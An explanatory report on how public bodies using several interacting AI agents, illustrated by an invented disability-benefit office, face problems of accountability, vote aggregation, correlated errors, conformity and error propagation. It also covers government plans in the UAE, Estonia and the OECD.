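# Accountability and coherence of public decisions made with multiple interacting AI agents

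## Public decisions made by groups of AI agents

For decades, public bodies have used software to settle tax, benefit and licensing cases, mostly by running rules that programmers had written out in full. AI agents, which have appeared in the last few years, work towards a goal and decide many of the steps themselves. Some governments now plan to use AI agents to help make public decisions, and in some of these plans several agents each do part of the work and pass it on. Decisions made this way may be incoherent if the parts produced by separate agents don't fit together. It also becomes harder to say who is accountable for the result as more contributors work on a case.

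### What an agent does

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats until it judges the task done. Suppose the task is to find a claimant's latest hospital report. The agent searches the records system, gets an error because the surname does not match, tries the name on an older form, finds the report and stops. A conventional program would have halted at the error unless its author had foreseen it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as the defining feature of an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department. Under their definition, a system without the loop is not an agent, however capable its model.

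Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model, a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, does the planning. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. The scaffold adds tools and services, such as a memory or access to a database. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the system waits for a person's consent. These are the obvious place for a public body to put an official. By "planning", Reid and colleagues mean that the system produces output that would pass for planning if it came from a person, and they imply nothing about understanding or intent.

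A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs affect one another's work. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes information or work to another. The principal is the person or body on whose authority an agent acts. In government, this is usually an agency whose powers come from a statute.

### A benefit office with five agents

The example from here on is an invented disability-benefit office that uses five agents to decide 100,000 cases a month. The intake agent reads the application and its attachments and creates a case file. The medical evidence agent collects doctors' reports and summarizes them as findings about what the claimant can and cannot do. The eligibility agent compares those findings with the conditions of the benefit and proposes to grant or refuse it. The fraud-check agent compares the file with other records and scores the risk that it contains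 false information. The decision-letter agent writes to the claimant with the outcome and the reasons. Officials set up the agents and can open any file.

One organisation controls all five agents, an arrangement that Reid and colleagues call singular governance. This is the easiest case to govern. When other organisations' agents are also involved, some failures are outside any single organisation's control.

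The simplest way to connect the five agents is in a chain, in the order just given. Each case then involves four handoffs, so the office has 400,000 handoffs a month. The decision-letter agent may never receive a doctor's report, only what three other agents have produced from it.

The office could instead use an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task into parts, gives them to other agents and assembles the results. The orchestrator might send a file for a medical evidence check and a fraud check at the same time, request a missing scan, and skip the fraud check on a renewal where nothing has changed. The steps then differ from case to case, and the decision depends a good deal on what the orchestrator passes to each agent and which results it uses.

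Several agents can also act as a committee, doing the same job and voting on the result. For example, three eligibility agents read the file separately, and the office takes the majority's answer. If a refusal requires all three votes instead of two, the office will probably refuse fewer people, and it won't refuse more. Designers can combine these arrangements, for instance by making a committee one link in a chain.

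### Case decisions and policy choices

A case decision is a public body's decision about one person or organisation, such as granting or refusing a benefit. Legal definitions of a decision differ from this one and between countries. A policy choice is a decision about the rules, aims or priorities that apply to many cases. Any system that handles cases in bulk contains policy choices, including some that nobody announced, although most people expect a legislature or a minister to make such choices with some public notice.

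*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that declines benefits to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. In practice, the rule may exclude women who have taken maternity leave, although it mentions neither sex nor children. The paper also cites the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who argued in 2002 that computerisation moves discretion from the officials who deal with individual cases into the software. American benefit systems support this argument. Florida, Texas and California have run eligibility platforms with hand-written rules, and according to legal scholarship the paper draws on, the failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from distortions of policy embedded in the code.

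Suppose the benefit office's fraud-check agent scores each file from 0 to 100, and the office holds back payment on every file above 80. If 3% of the office's 100,000 monthly files score above 80 and 6% score above 70, lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 delays payment to another 3,000 people a month. Neither threshold appears in any statute, and the person who entered it may have thought of it as a technical setting rather than a policy decision.

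A ranking rule can do the same without a threshold. If the office's investigators can open only 2,000 files a month, the order of the queue determines whom they investigate. Ranking files by the money at stake leads them mostly to people with severe disabilities and large awards, while ranking by the probability of an error leads them to people with complicated paperwork. Either order may be defensible, but choosing between them means setting priorities.

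Policy choices, such as how old medical evidence can be, are harder to find in AI agents than in older software. In a hand-coded system, an auditor can find the line that sets the limit at six months. An agent may be instructed only to "obtain recent medical evidence". The limit then depends on how the model interprets "recent", which may mean six months in one file and a year in the next. The office ends up applying one or more limits that are not written down anywhere.

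As a workable test, a parameter counts as policy if changing it would alter the outcome for many people in a way that they or their representatives could reasonably dispute. The fraud threshold easily meets this test, but the font of the decision letter does not. Whether governments should delegate policy choices to agents at all is a question for democratic theory, but it is hard to ask about a choice that nobody has noticed.

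### Accountability and coherence

In 2007, Bovens also gave a definition of accountability that scholars of public administration use widely. He defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is the body or public the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or the voters. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is stricter than everyday usage. Under this definition, an agency that publishes its error rates is transparent but not yet accountable if nobody is in a position to question them.

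When a claimant appeals to a tribunal against a refusal, the office must tell the tribunal how it reached the decision. The tribunal questions the office about, say, a doctor's report that is listed in the file but not addressed in the refusal letter. It can then set the refusal aside. The information for the tribunal has to come from the trace, the recorded sequence of what each of the five agents received, did and passed on. Someone has to be able to answer questions about it. The consequences have to fall on a person or an organisation, because an agent has no job to lose and no money to pay damages.

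It is hard to decide which person or organisation should be held accountable. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, researchers discuss the official who relied on a system's output, the agency that deployed it and the vendor that built it. They think agents complicate this because responsibility shifts from discrete moments of decision to a process that runs over time. In the benefit office, one agent summarised, another compared and a third wrote a letter, so there may be no moment at which anyone refused the claim.

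Coherence means consistency, and a public decision can lack it in four places:

- Among the parts of one decision. The medical evidence agent finds that a woman cannot walk 50 metres, and the letter refuses her because she can walk 200.
- Between like cases. Two men with the same condition and equivalent reports apply in the same week, and only the one who typed his form receives the benefit.
- Over time. The office refuses an applicant in March and would have accepted the same application in September, although the law has not changed. The supplier has updated the model.
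- Between agencies. The benefit office finds a man unfit for any work, while the employment service cuts his allowance because he has not looked for a job.

Coherence does not guarantee correct decisions, since an office that refused everybody with the same letter would be perfectly coherent. It does not guarantee accountability either, because a consistent system may still have nobody who answers for it. But incoherence directly damages accountability. When the refusal letter and the findings disagree, the tribunal receives reasons that did not produce the refusal, and it questions the office about the wrong thing.

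### Plans and systems in use

The United Arab Emirates, whose government does not face competitive elections, has announced the most sweeping plan. In April 2026 the prime minister said that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopted it. In Bovens's terms this is an accountability relation, with real consequences for the actor, but the ministers must answer for adoption, and the announcement has no comparable provision for wrong decisions.

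In May the Cabinet approved a list of first-phase services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a training programme for 80,000 federal employees. It also told each ministry and agency to form a team under its own head to set targets and indicators for the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The ministries and agencies being assessed therefore help define success.

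The first four agents followed the same month. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes one each for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Most of them assist staff. The tax agent, for example, is meant to improve data verification and review, and the description does not mention it issuing assessments to taxpayers. It also does not mention any handoffs among the four agents. The most agents in use in that account are at ADNOC, the state oil company, whose chief executive reported more than 115 in functions such as finance, procurement and auditing.

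From August the programme began to extend to policy choices. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reported that a workshop for more than 100 federal officials opened a "strategic track" covering strategy, foresight and policies, under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables". In September the government unveiled an AI adviser to the Cabinet, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* in Gulf News. A week later the council in charge of the programme reviewed its progress. According to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), the first phase was devoted to building skills, surveying government services and setting priorities. The projects that ministries had submitted had not yet been launched.

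On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy, along with a shared platform called FedAI on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. According to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, the strategy aims to halve the time that government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, though the 90% figure means little without a measure of current accuracy. A public-facing agent called Mira is due in March 2027. The wording has also softened since April, and the strategy now refers to models "supported by" agentic AI across half of operations, services and procedures. This could mean that an agent refuses a licence, or that it only retrieves a file for the clerk who refuses it. *UAE's next AI leap*, by Gokulan, reports that on 27 November the government named 17 technology partners for FedAI,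 so the agents' actions will depend on many suppliers.

Governments in electoral democracies use AI widely but, as far as published evidence shows, use few agents. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of 36 member countries, most of them rich democracies, used AI of some kind in at least one area of government. It found uptake strongest in internal processes and public services, and warned of a growing number of pilots with little potential to scale.

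Estonia has the clearest example of a government moving towards agents. Its chatbot, Bürokratt, began with hand-coded rules, and Rystrøm and colleagues describe an upgrade in which a language model orchestrates searches across the state's data systems to handle complicated queries. The long-term plan is for Bürokratt to coordinate the agents of different agencies, but for now it handles citizens' questions and does not decide their cases. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, is further from being an agent because it only answers questions and takes no action of its own.

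*Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026) sets out the purpose of a new OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, which is to work out what governing with such systems should look like in practice. The group's members come from governments in different parts of the world, and it sits under the OECD's working party of senior digital government officials. The members expect real benefits, but they agree that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep the systems safe and trustworthy. They define agentic AI as generally meaning several coordinated agents that work autonomously over extended periods, so a single assistant for procurement staff would probably not qualify.

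Research on deployed systems is scarce. Rystrøm and colleagues call agentic systems "still in their infancy" and report that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well they perform administrative tasks. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with organisations that develop and use agents. These interviews are useful for learning what practitioners worry about, but they are a poor measure of how often the systems are wrong. Older studies of government AI are useful only when read with care, because 41% of the 91 influential papers from 2019 to 2025 that Rystrøm and colleagues examined drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. Much of the evidence on how groups of agents fail therefore has to come from laboratory experiments, and much of the evidence on how such failures affect citizens has to come from the simpler software that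 governments have used for years.

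## How separate agents' findings are combined into one decision

An office that gives the same claim to several agents needs a rule for turning their answers into one decision. Majority voting, which most designers would try first, can produce a decision that contradicts its own grounds, even when every agent has reasoned correctly from what it found. It also protects against mistakes only to the extent that the agents make different ones.

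### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the benefit is due only to an applicant who is resident in the country and unable to work. Three eligibility agents read the same file and give these answers:

| | Resident? | Unable to work? | Benefit due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each agent's own answers are consistent. Two of the three agents accept each condition, but two of the three reject the benefit that follows from the conditions.

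Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers now call the general version the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Two find that there was a valid contract, and two find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, but only one finds both and holds the defendant liable.

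The dilemma would be uncommon in the benefit office but not negligible. Suppose each agent is right about each condition 90% of the time, all errors are independent, and the applicant qualifies. The pattern in the table then occurs when one agent is wrong only about residence, another is wrong only about work, and the third is right about both. The probability is 6 × 0.81 × 0.09 × 0.09, or 3.9%. If 50,000 qualifying people applied each month, about 2,000 of them would be affected.

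A majority's answers are less likely to be consistent when there are more questions and more varied opinions. Kopecky and Betz (2024), in *Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups*, simulated groups of 51 members voting on 20 connected propositions. The majority's answers were consistent in 95% of runs with the least diverse groups and in 29% of runs with the most diverse. The members were simple simulated reasoners, and a benefit with two conditions is a much easier problem, so the percentages don't carry over to that case. More diversity probably still makes inconsistency more likely, which is awkward because designers mix different agents to get varied opinions.

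### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majorities. Their theorem concerns a group that judges at least two separate propositions (here "resident" and "unable to work"), the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each member's judgements are complete, meaning that the member accepts either each proposition or its negation. They are consistent, so the member never accepts both. They are also deductively closed, which means that the member accepts whatever follows logically from the other propositions it accepts. The group's judgements should have the same three properties, and the rule that produces them should satisfy three conditions:

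- Universal domain. The rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity. Exchanging the members' judgements among them makes no difference to the result, so no member counts for more than another.
- Systematicity. The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

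No rule can do all of this, as the three agents in the table show. "Resident", "unable to work" and "not both" each have two supporters (B and C in the case of "not both"). Under anonymity only the number of supporters matters, and under systematicity the same number must have the same effect on every proposition. The rule must therefore accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, the office contradicts itself by holding that the applicant is resident, is unable to work, and is not both. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both", so completeness requires it to accept "resident and unable to work". Deductive closure then requires it to accept "resident", which it has already rejected.

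The conditions conflict because systematicity requires the group to decide each proposition separately, while consistency depends on how the propositions fit together. Requiring unanimity doesn't avoid the conflict, since the group then accepts none of the three statements. With an even number of agents, the conflict arises sooner, when their votes tie between "both" and "not both".

Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit concede that it is demanding. In *Collective Wisdom*, List reports a later theorem, proved with the economist Franz Dietrich, about dropping anonymity instead. If the propositions are suitably connected and the other requirements are kept, the only consistent rules are those that always follow one fixed member or always reverse that member's judgements.

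### Four ways out and the reasons they leave

The office can have the agents vote on each condition and derive the result from those votes. The applicant in the table then receives the benefit, and the letter can give reasons that a majority supports: she is resident and she is unable to work. Kopecky and Betz object that an expert panel using this method may publish a conclusion that most of its experts deny. The objection has less force against a committee of agents. Unlike human experts, eligibility agents have no reputation attached to the conclusion and no claim to have their overall verdicts respected, and the applicant has a strong interest in reasons that match the result.

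Voting on the conditions is also more accurate for people who qualify. With the same agents, each right 90% of the time about each condition, the office correctly grants 94.5% of these people's claims, against 90.5% if the agents vote directly on the benefit. However, it also wrongly grants 2.7% of claims from applicants who fail exactly one condition, against 2.3% with a direct vote. List shows that the gap in recognising valid claims can become extreme. An agent that is right 65% of the time about each of two conditions will recognise a fully valid claim only 42% of the time, so a direct vote on the benefit gets worse at recognising valid claims as the committee grows.

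Choosing the conditions for this method is a policy choice. List warns that whoever writes them can steer the outcome. For example, "unable to work" could be one question, or it could be two, about the applicant's old job and about any other job. The committee may reach a different result on the same evidence depending on which version it uses.

If the agents vote only on whether to grant the benefit, they refuse it, and the office then has trouble explaining why. B refuses because the applicant can work, and C because she is not resident, but a majority of the agents rejects each ground. A refusal letter that gave either ground would contradict the committee's findings, but without a ground the applicant would have nothing to contest. This matters wherever the law requires an agency to give reasons.

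The committee could also vote on the questions in a fixed order, with earlier answers binding later ones. If it votes on residence and then on work, the result is a grant. If it votes on the benefit first, the answer is no. If it then votes that she is resident, the office must conclude that she can work, although two agents found that she can't. If it votes on work second instead, the office must conclude that she is not resident. The same file can therefore lead to a grant or to a refusal on either of two grounds. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and by September its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide about other spending. An orchestrator that chose a new order for each file would treat like cases differently for no reason that an applicant could discover.

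The office can also let one agent decide. The applicant gets the benefit if that agent is A, and a refusal with a clear and consistent reason if it is B or C. But the office loses the information in the other agents' answers, and a single agent that is 90% accurate on each condition is right about both only 81% of the time. List and Pettit mention a milder version, in which an authority steps in only when the votes conflict. That authority could be an official, who could then give their own reason for the decision. Sending an official every file on which any agent dissents about either condition would create far more work, since with these agents that would be 47% of all files.

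For a benefit with statutory conditions, voting on each condition in a fixed, published list seems the best of the four, mainly because the applicant can see what the office found and dispute it. It is still a compromise. Dietrich and List have since studied problems with many possible answers, and LMU's announcement of their work, *How groups make good decisions* (2026), reports that consistency, accuracy and protection against strategic voting often can't all be achieved together. List considers the results relevant to systems in which several AI agents pool information.

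### How much protection a vote gives

All these percentages assume that the agents err independently. If each of three agents answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, the majority is correct with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three agents are each right with probability p = 0.9 and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right with probability 0.729 (all three right) + 0.243 (exactly two right), or 97.2%. For any odd number N of agents, the probability is the sum of C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ for k from (N + 1)/2 to N, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from N. With five agents, it rises to 99.1%. Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, states that if members judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. But if the agents' errors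 coincide completely, the majority is right only 90% of the time, however many agents vote.

Most real committees fall between these cases. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent voters a committee of N agents is equivalent to: N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' being right. With ρ = 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than two. The formula measures how much the vote varies, so it doesn't translate directly into accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives an accuracy limit from a model in which a hidden factor affects all the agents. If that factor accounts for half the variation behind each agent's answer, an unlimited number of agents that are each right 90% of the time would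 together be right 96.5% of the time, which is less often than three independent agents of the same individual accuracy.

Voting helps more on questions with many possible answers, because wrong answers can differ from one another while correct ones agree. A benefit office deciding whether someone is unable to work gets little of this advantage, because the question has only two answers and any two agents that are wrong have given the same one.

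When two language models both answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. For pairs of models, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options and random choice would give 13%. Accurate models had more closely correlated errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim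 and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The models in that study included Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, from 2024. The problem was still there in October 2026, when *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

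Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. Their 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote scored some ten points higher. It lost to the best model partly because the committee included two models that scored below 60%. Flaws in the test also caused some of the agreement between models. Several questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) had already found a similar flaw while examining questions on which 37 models failed together. Even allowing for bad questions, it is not safe to assume that models' answers to legal questions are independent, as the 97.2% figure requires.

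### Agents that see one another's answers

Agents can also reach a false consensus, agreeing on a wrong answer, because they defer to one another. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading scripted replies from other models. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that the models changed to their peers' wrong answer.

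| Peers' replies | General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | Hard science, multiple choice (GPQA) | Factual recall, free answer (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Unanimously wrong group of four | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |

Some of the correct answers had been lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that a model had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. Faced with a unanimous group, models still gave up 14.7% of these on general knowledge and 34.4% on hard science. The rate for individual models ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% on general knowledge. More accurate models yielded less often, but larger ones did not. Models yielded most often when they had no way to check the answer. An agent assessing a claimant's date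 of arrival in the country would be in that position unless it could look the date up.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a lower rate. With seven wrong peers, 12 open-weight models switched to the group's answer in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so neither rate predicts what would happen in a benefit office. Both also used scripted peers and open-weight models, which are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. If deference declines as accuracy improves, it should be a smaller problem in the strongest models, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that shared errors will be a larger one.

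The order in which agents answer can also affect how often they agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, gave 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from early 2025. When GPT and Claude answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round on 66% of the dilemmas. When Claude answered first and GPT could read its verdict, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90%. When GPT answered first, they agreed on 40%. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the experiment measured conformity rather than error. The results suggest that an orchestrator could change how unanimous a committee appears just by calling its agents in a different order.

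A vote after discussion does not necessarily record what each agent would have found alone. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of agents that had yielded to a majority and found that the activations still represented the agents' original premise, though a trace of the final votes would show only agreement.

### Blind voting, mixed models and an assigned dissenter

Blind voting, in which every agent commits to an answer before it can read the others', prevents agents from deferring to one another in the first vote. It takes little extra effort, and the office can record the original answers before any discussion begins. But it also prevents agents from correcting one another's mistakes before they vote. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models that had answered a general-knowledge question wrongly switched to the correct answer about 60% of the time when their peers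 unanimously gave it. An office could keep some of that benefit by letting the agents discuss only the files on which their blind votes differ. Blind voting doesn't correct errors that the agents share from the start. If all three eligibility agents read the medical evidence agent's summary, an error in that summary reaches all of them, so at least one agent should work from the doctors' reports.

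Mixing models from different suppliers should reduce shared errors, but the measured gain is modest. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed in their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the Helm questions. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6. A mixed committee may also include weaker members. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that an equal vote is the best rule when the agents are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If accuracy differs, the best weight for an agent in a yes-or-no vote is ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is its accuracy. An agent that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, while two agents at 80% have a combined weight of 2.77, so they could never outvote it. To use these weights, the office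 would need to know each agent's accuracy on the office's own cases, which requires a good sample of files with reliable answers.

Groups that mix different models also need blind voting. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models yielded to a wrong majority in 6.9% of trials when its members were labelled as another model family, compared with 13.3% when there were no labels. How much the models discounted the majority's answer depended on the label, not on whether the answer was right. The meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" led them to discount it even more.

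The evidence for assigning a dissenter is the weakest. In the table above, one correct dissenter reduced yielding from 22.8% to 15.3% on general knowledge, but an office can't ensure that a dissenter is correct without already knowing the answer. Hussain and Nielbo tested a published "devil's advocate" method, which adds a second wrong answer to the discussion. Models kept only 1.5 points more of their correct answers, a change that could be chance, and results were worse for 14 of the 23 models. Soffer and colleagues found that even a correct dissenter made no difference when it came from the majority's own group. When the wrong majority was from the model's own group, a correct dissenter from a rival group increased yielding from 16.7% to 21.4%.

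Telling agents to stand firm has a drawback too, because it can make them reject valid corrections. With the most effective published instruction that Hussain and Nielbo tested, models kept 7.9 points more of their correct answers on general knowledge, but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections from peers who were right. Working through the problem before answering improved both figures, but only in subjects such as mathematics, where a model can derive the answer. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking facts up would help more widely, but they did not test it. An agent that queries the residence register would probably help the benefit office more than one told to disagree.

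An office should be careful about treating agreement among agents as a sign of quality. Suppose three agents, each correct 90% of the time, vote on a yes-or-no question in each of 100,000 files. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2,800 files. One agent dissents in 2,700 of those, so an official who reviewed every split vote would see nearly all the mistakes. If their errors coincide completely, the majority is wrong in 10,000 files, all by unanimous vote.

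## How errors pass from one agent to the next

Suppose the disability benefit requires a condition that has lasted at least six months. A woman applies on 20 October 2026 and writes that hers began on 5/4/2026, meaning 5 April. The intake agent takes the first number as the month and records 4 May. The medical evidence agent requests hospital records from 4 May onwards, so the report of her April admission never reaches the file. The eligibility agent correctly calculates that five and a half months have passed since 4 May and proposes a refusal. The fraud-check agent finds a sick note from April in another record and raises her fraud score because the dates conflict. The decision-letter agent then writes that her condition began on 4 May.

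Only the intake agent made a mistake. The other four did their jobs using the wrong date, and that date excluded the hospital report that could have exposed the error.

An error in a multi-agent system can go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failed runs of such systems back to the step where each went wrong. In one collection of runs, a misread observation took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for an invented fact, although only ten runs involved misreading. In 90% of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the run contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it.

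### Why the next agent accepts the mistake

Even if the medical evidence agent had been given the April report, it might have kept the wrong date. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions supplied with the evidence needed to answer them. Each model answered once from the evidence alone and once after also reading a message with another model's answer. Of the 2,667 questions the models answered correctly from the evidence alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after reading the message. The rate was 32% for the worst combination of model and benchmark. The 11.1% includes questions on which the message was correct, so the risk from a wrong message is higher.

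Gong and colleagues inspected 82 of these reversals and found that in 77 the model had copied the specific mistake in the message. On the benchmark with enough data to tell, neither labelling the message as unverified nor telling the model to put the evidence first made a measurable difference. Letting the model answer before it read the message did not protect it either.

An office can't solve this by stopping its agents from messaging one another, because most messages are useful. When the sender was right, removing its message lowered the receiver's accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points.

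### What free text loses and required fields keep

Handoffs can also damage correct information. A doctor may write that a condition "probably" began in April, but if a summary drops "probably", the eligibility agent will receive April as a firm date. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such qualifiers, and limits on who may see a fact, survive when one agent summarises a conversation for another. On a scale from 0 (lost) to 1 (intact), they averaged about 0.80 in free-text summaries and 0.57 in summaries limited to 25 words, while the facts themselves survived almost completely.

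Repeated summarising makes the loss worse. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that most of the loss occurs because agents write each note from the previous one. When the two strongest models instead wrote notes of the same length from the full record, they regained 70% and 82% of what they had lost on the hardest tasks. In the benefit office, the decision-letter agent should therefore be able to open the application and the doctors' reports as well as the latest summary.

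A sender may also leave something out, and the receiver may fill the gap with whatever is usual. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that receives a request with no departure airport, assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office, and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. They recommend structured handoffs, in which agents pass on a fixed set of required fields and an empty field stops the process. For the woman's date, the fields might look like this:

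| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start of condition, as written | 5/4/2026 |
| Start of condition, as interpreted | 4 May 2026 |
| Source | Application form, page 2 |
| Document from a doctor confirming the date | (empty) |

Because the field is empty, the file stays on hold until the medical evidence agent finds a document, and the agent can't limit its search to records after 4 May. The first field keeps the original characters, so ordinary software can also flag any date whose day and month could be swapped. A year has 132 such dates, which is too many to send to officials, but the software can settle most of them from the date format printed on the form.

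Required fields make omissions visible, but they don't make the entries true. A correctly formatted date can still be the wrong date. Wang and colleagues found that a field listing who could receive a sensitive fact prevented every leak in 48 tests on each of their two main models. When they put the wrong recipients in the field, the fact leaked in 44 of 48 tests. A field's content can also weaken as agents pass it on. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), summaries that kept the required structure still deactivated a restriction in 27.8% of 72 runs, although no agent took the forbidden action.

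### The arithmetic of a chain

If each of n agents is right with probability p and a single error makes the outcome wrong, the outcome is right with probability pⁿ. With five agents that are each right 98% of the time, the outcome is right 90.4% of the time (0.98⁵), so about 9,600 of the office's 100,000 monthly cases are decided wrongly. A final check that catches 60% of these leaves about 3,800. Without a check, each agent would have to be right 99.8% of the time to bring the number below 1,000.

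These figures depend on several assumptions, and the totals change a good deal when one of them fails:

- The agents' errors are independent. If all five agents fail on the same difficult files, only 2,000 outcomes are wrong. If no two ever fail on the same file, 10,000 are. Shared errors therefore lower the total in a chain, although in a committee they produce false consensus.
- No later agent corrects an earlier one. If each agent put right a quarter of the errors it received, about 5,900 wrong outcomes would remain before the final check.
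- Every error matters. If half of them were harmless, such as a misspelt street name, the total before the check would be about 4,900.
- The final check catches errors equally well wherever they began. If it compares the letter with the case file and never opens the application, it misses every mistake by the intake agent, and about 5,000 wrong outcomes remain after the check instead of 3,800.

The source a check compares an output against matters as much as the share of errors it catches. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the final output with the original task, since an agent can complete its own part perfectly while the overall result is wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain in which the later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

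Checks also raise false alarms. If the office's check flagged 5% of the correct cases, officials would have to open about 4,500 correct cases along with the 5,800 real errors. Similarly, a check that blocks suspicious handoffs between two agents will block some correct ones. Gong and colleagues calculated that blocking improves results only if at least about 66% of the blocked messages are wrong on a database task, and about 94% on a question-answering task.

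### How often later agents correct a mistake

Barrak (2025) measured correction directly in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in these roles on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and school examination subjects.

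As planner, GPT-4o was wrong on about 40% of the examination questions. When Claude and Gemini followed it, the final answer was wrong 9% of the time, so the later agents removed roughly three quarters of the errors. When GPT-4o filled all three roles, the final answer was wrong 23% of the time.

Later agents in Barrak's study corrected a much larger share of the errors they received than the reported repair rates of 1% to 10%. Those rates appear to be percentages of all the exam questions, including those that the previous agent had answered correctly. Reid and colleagues, however, cite the study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors.

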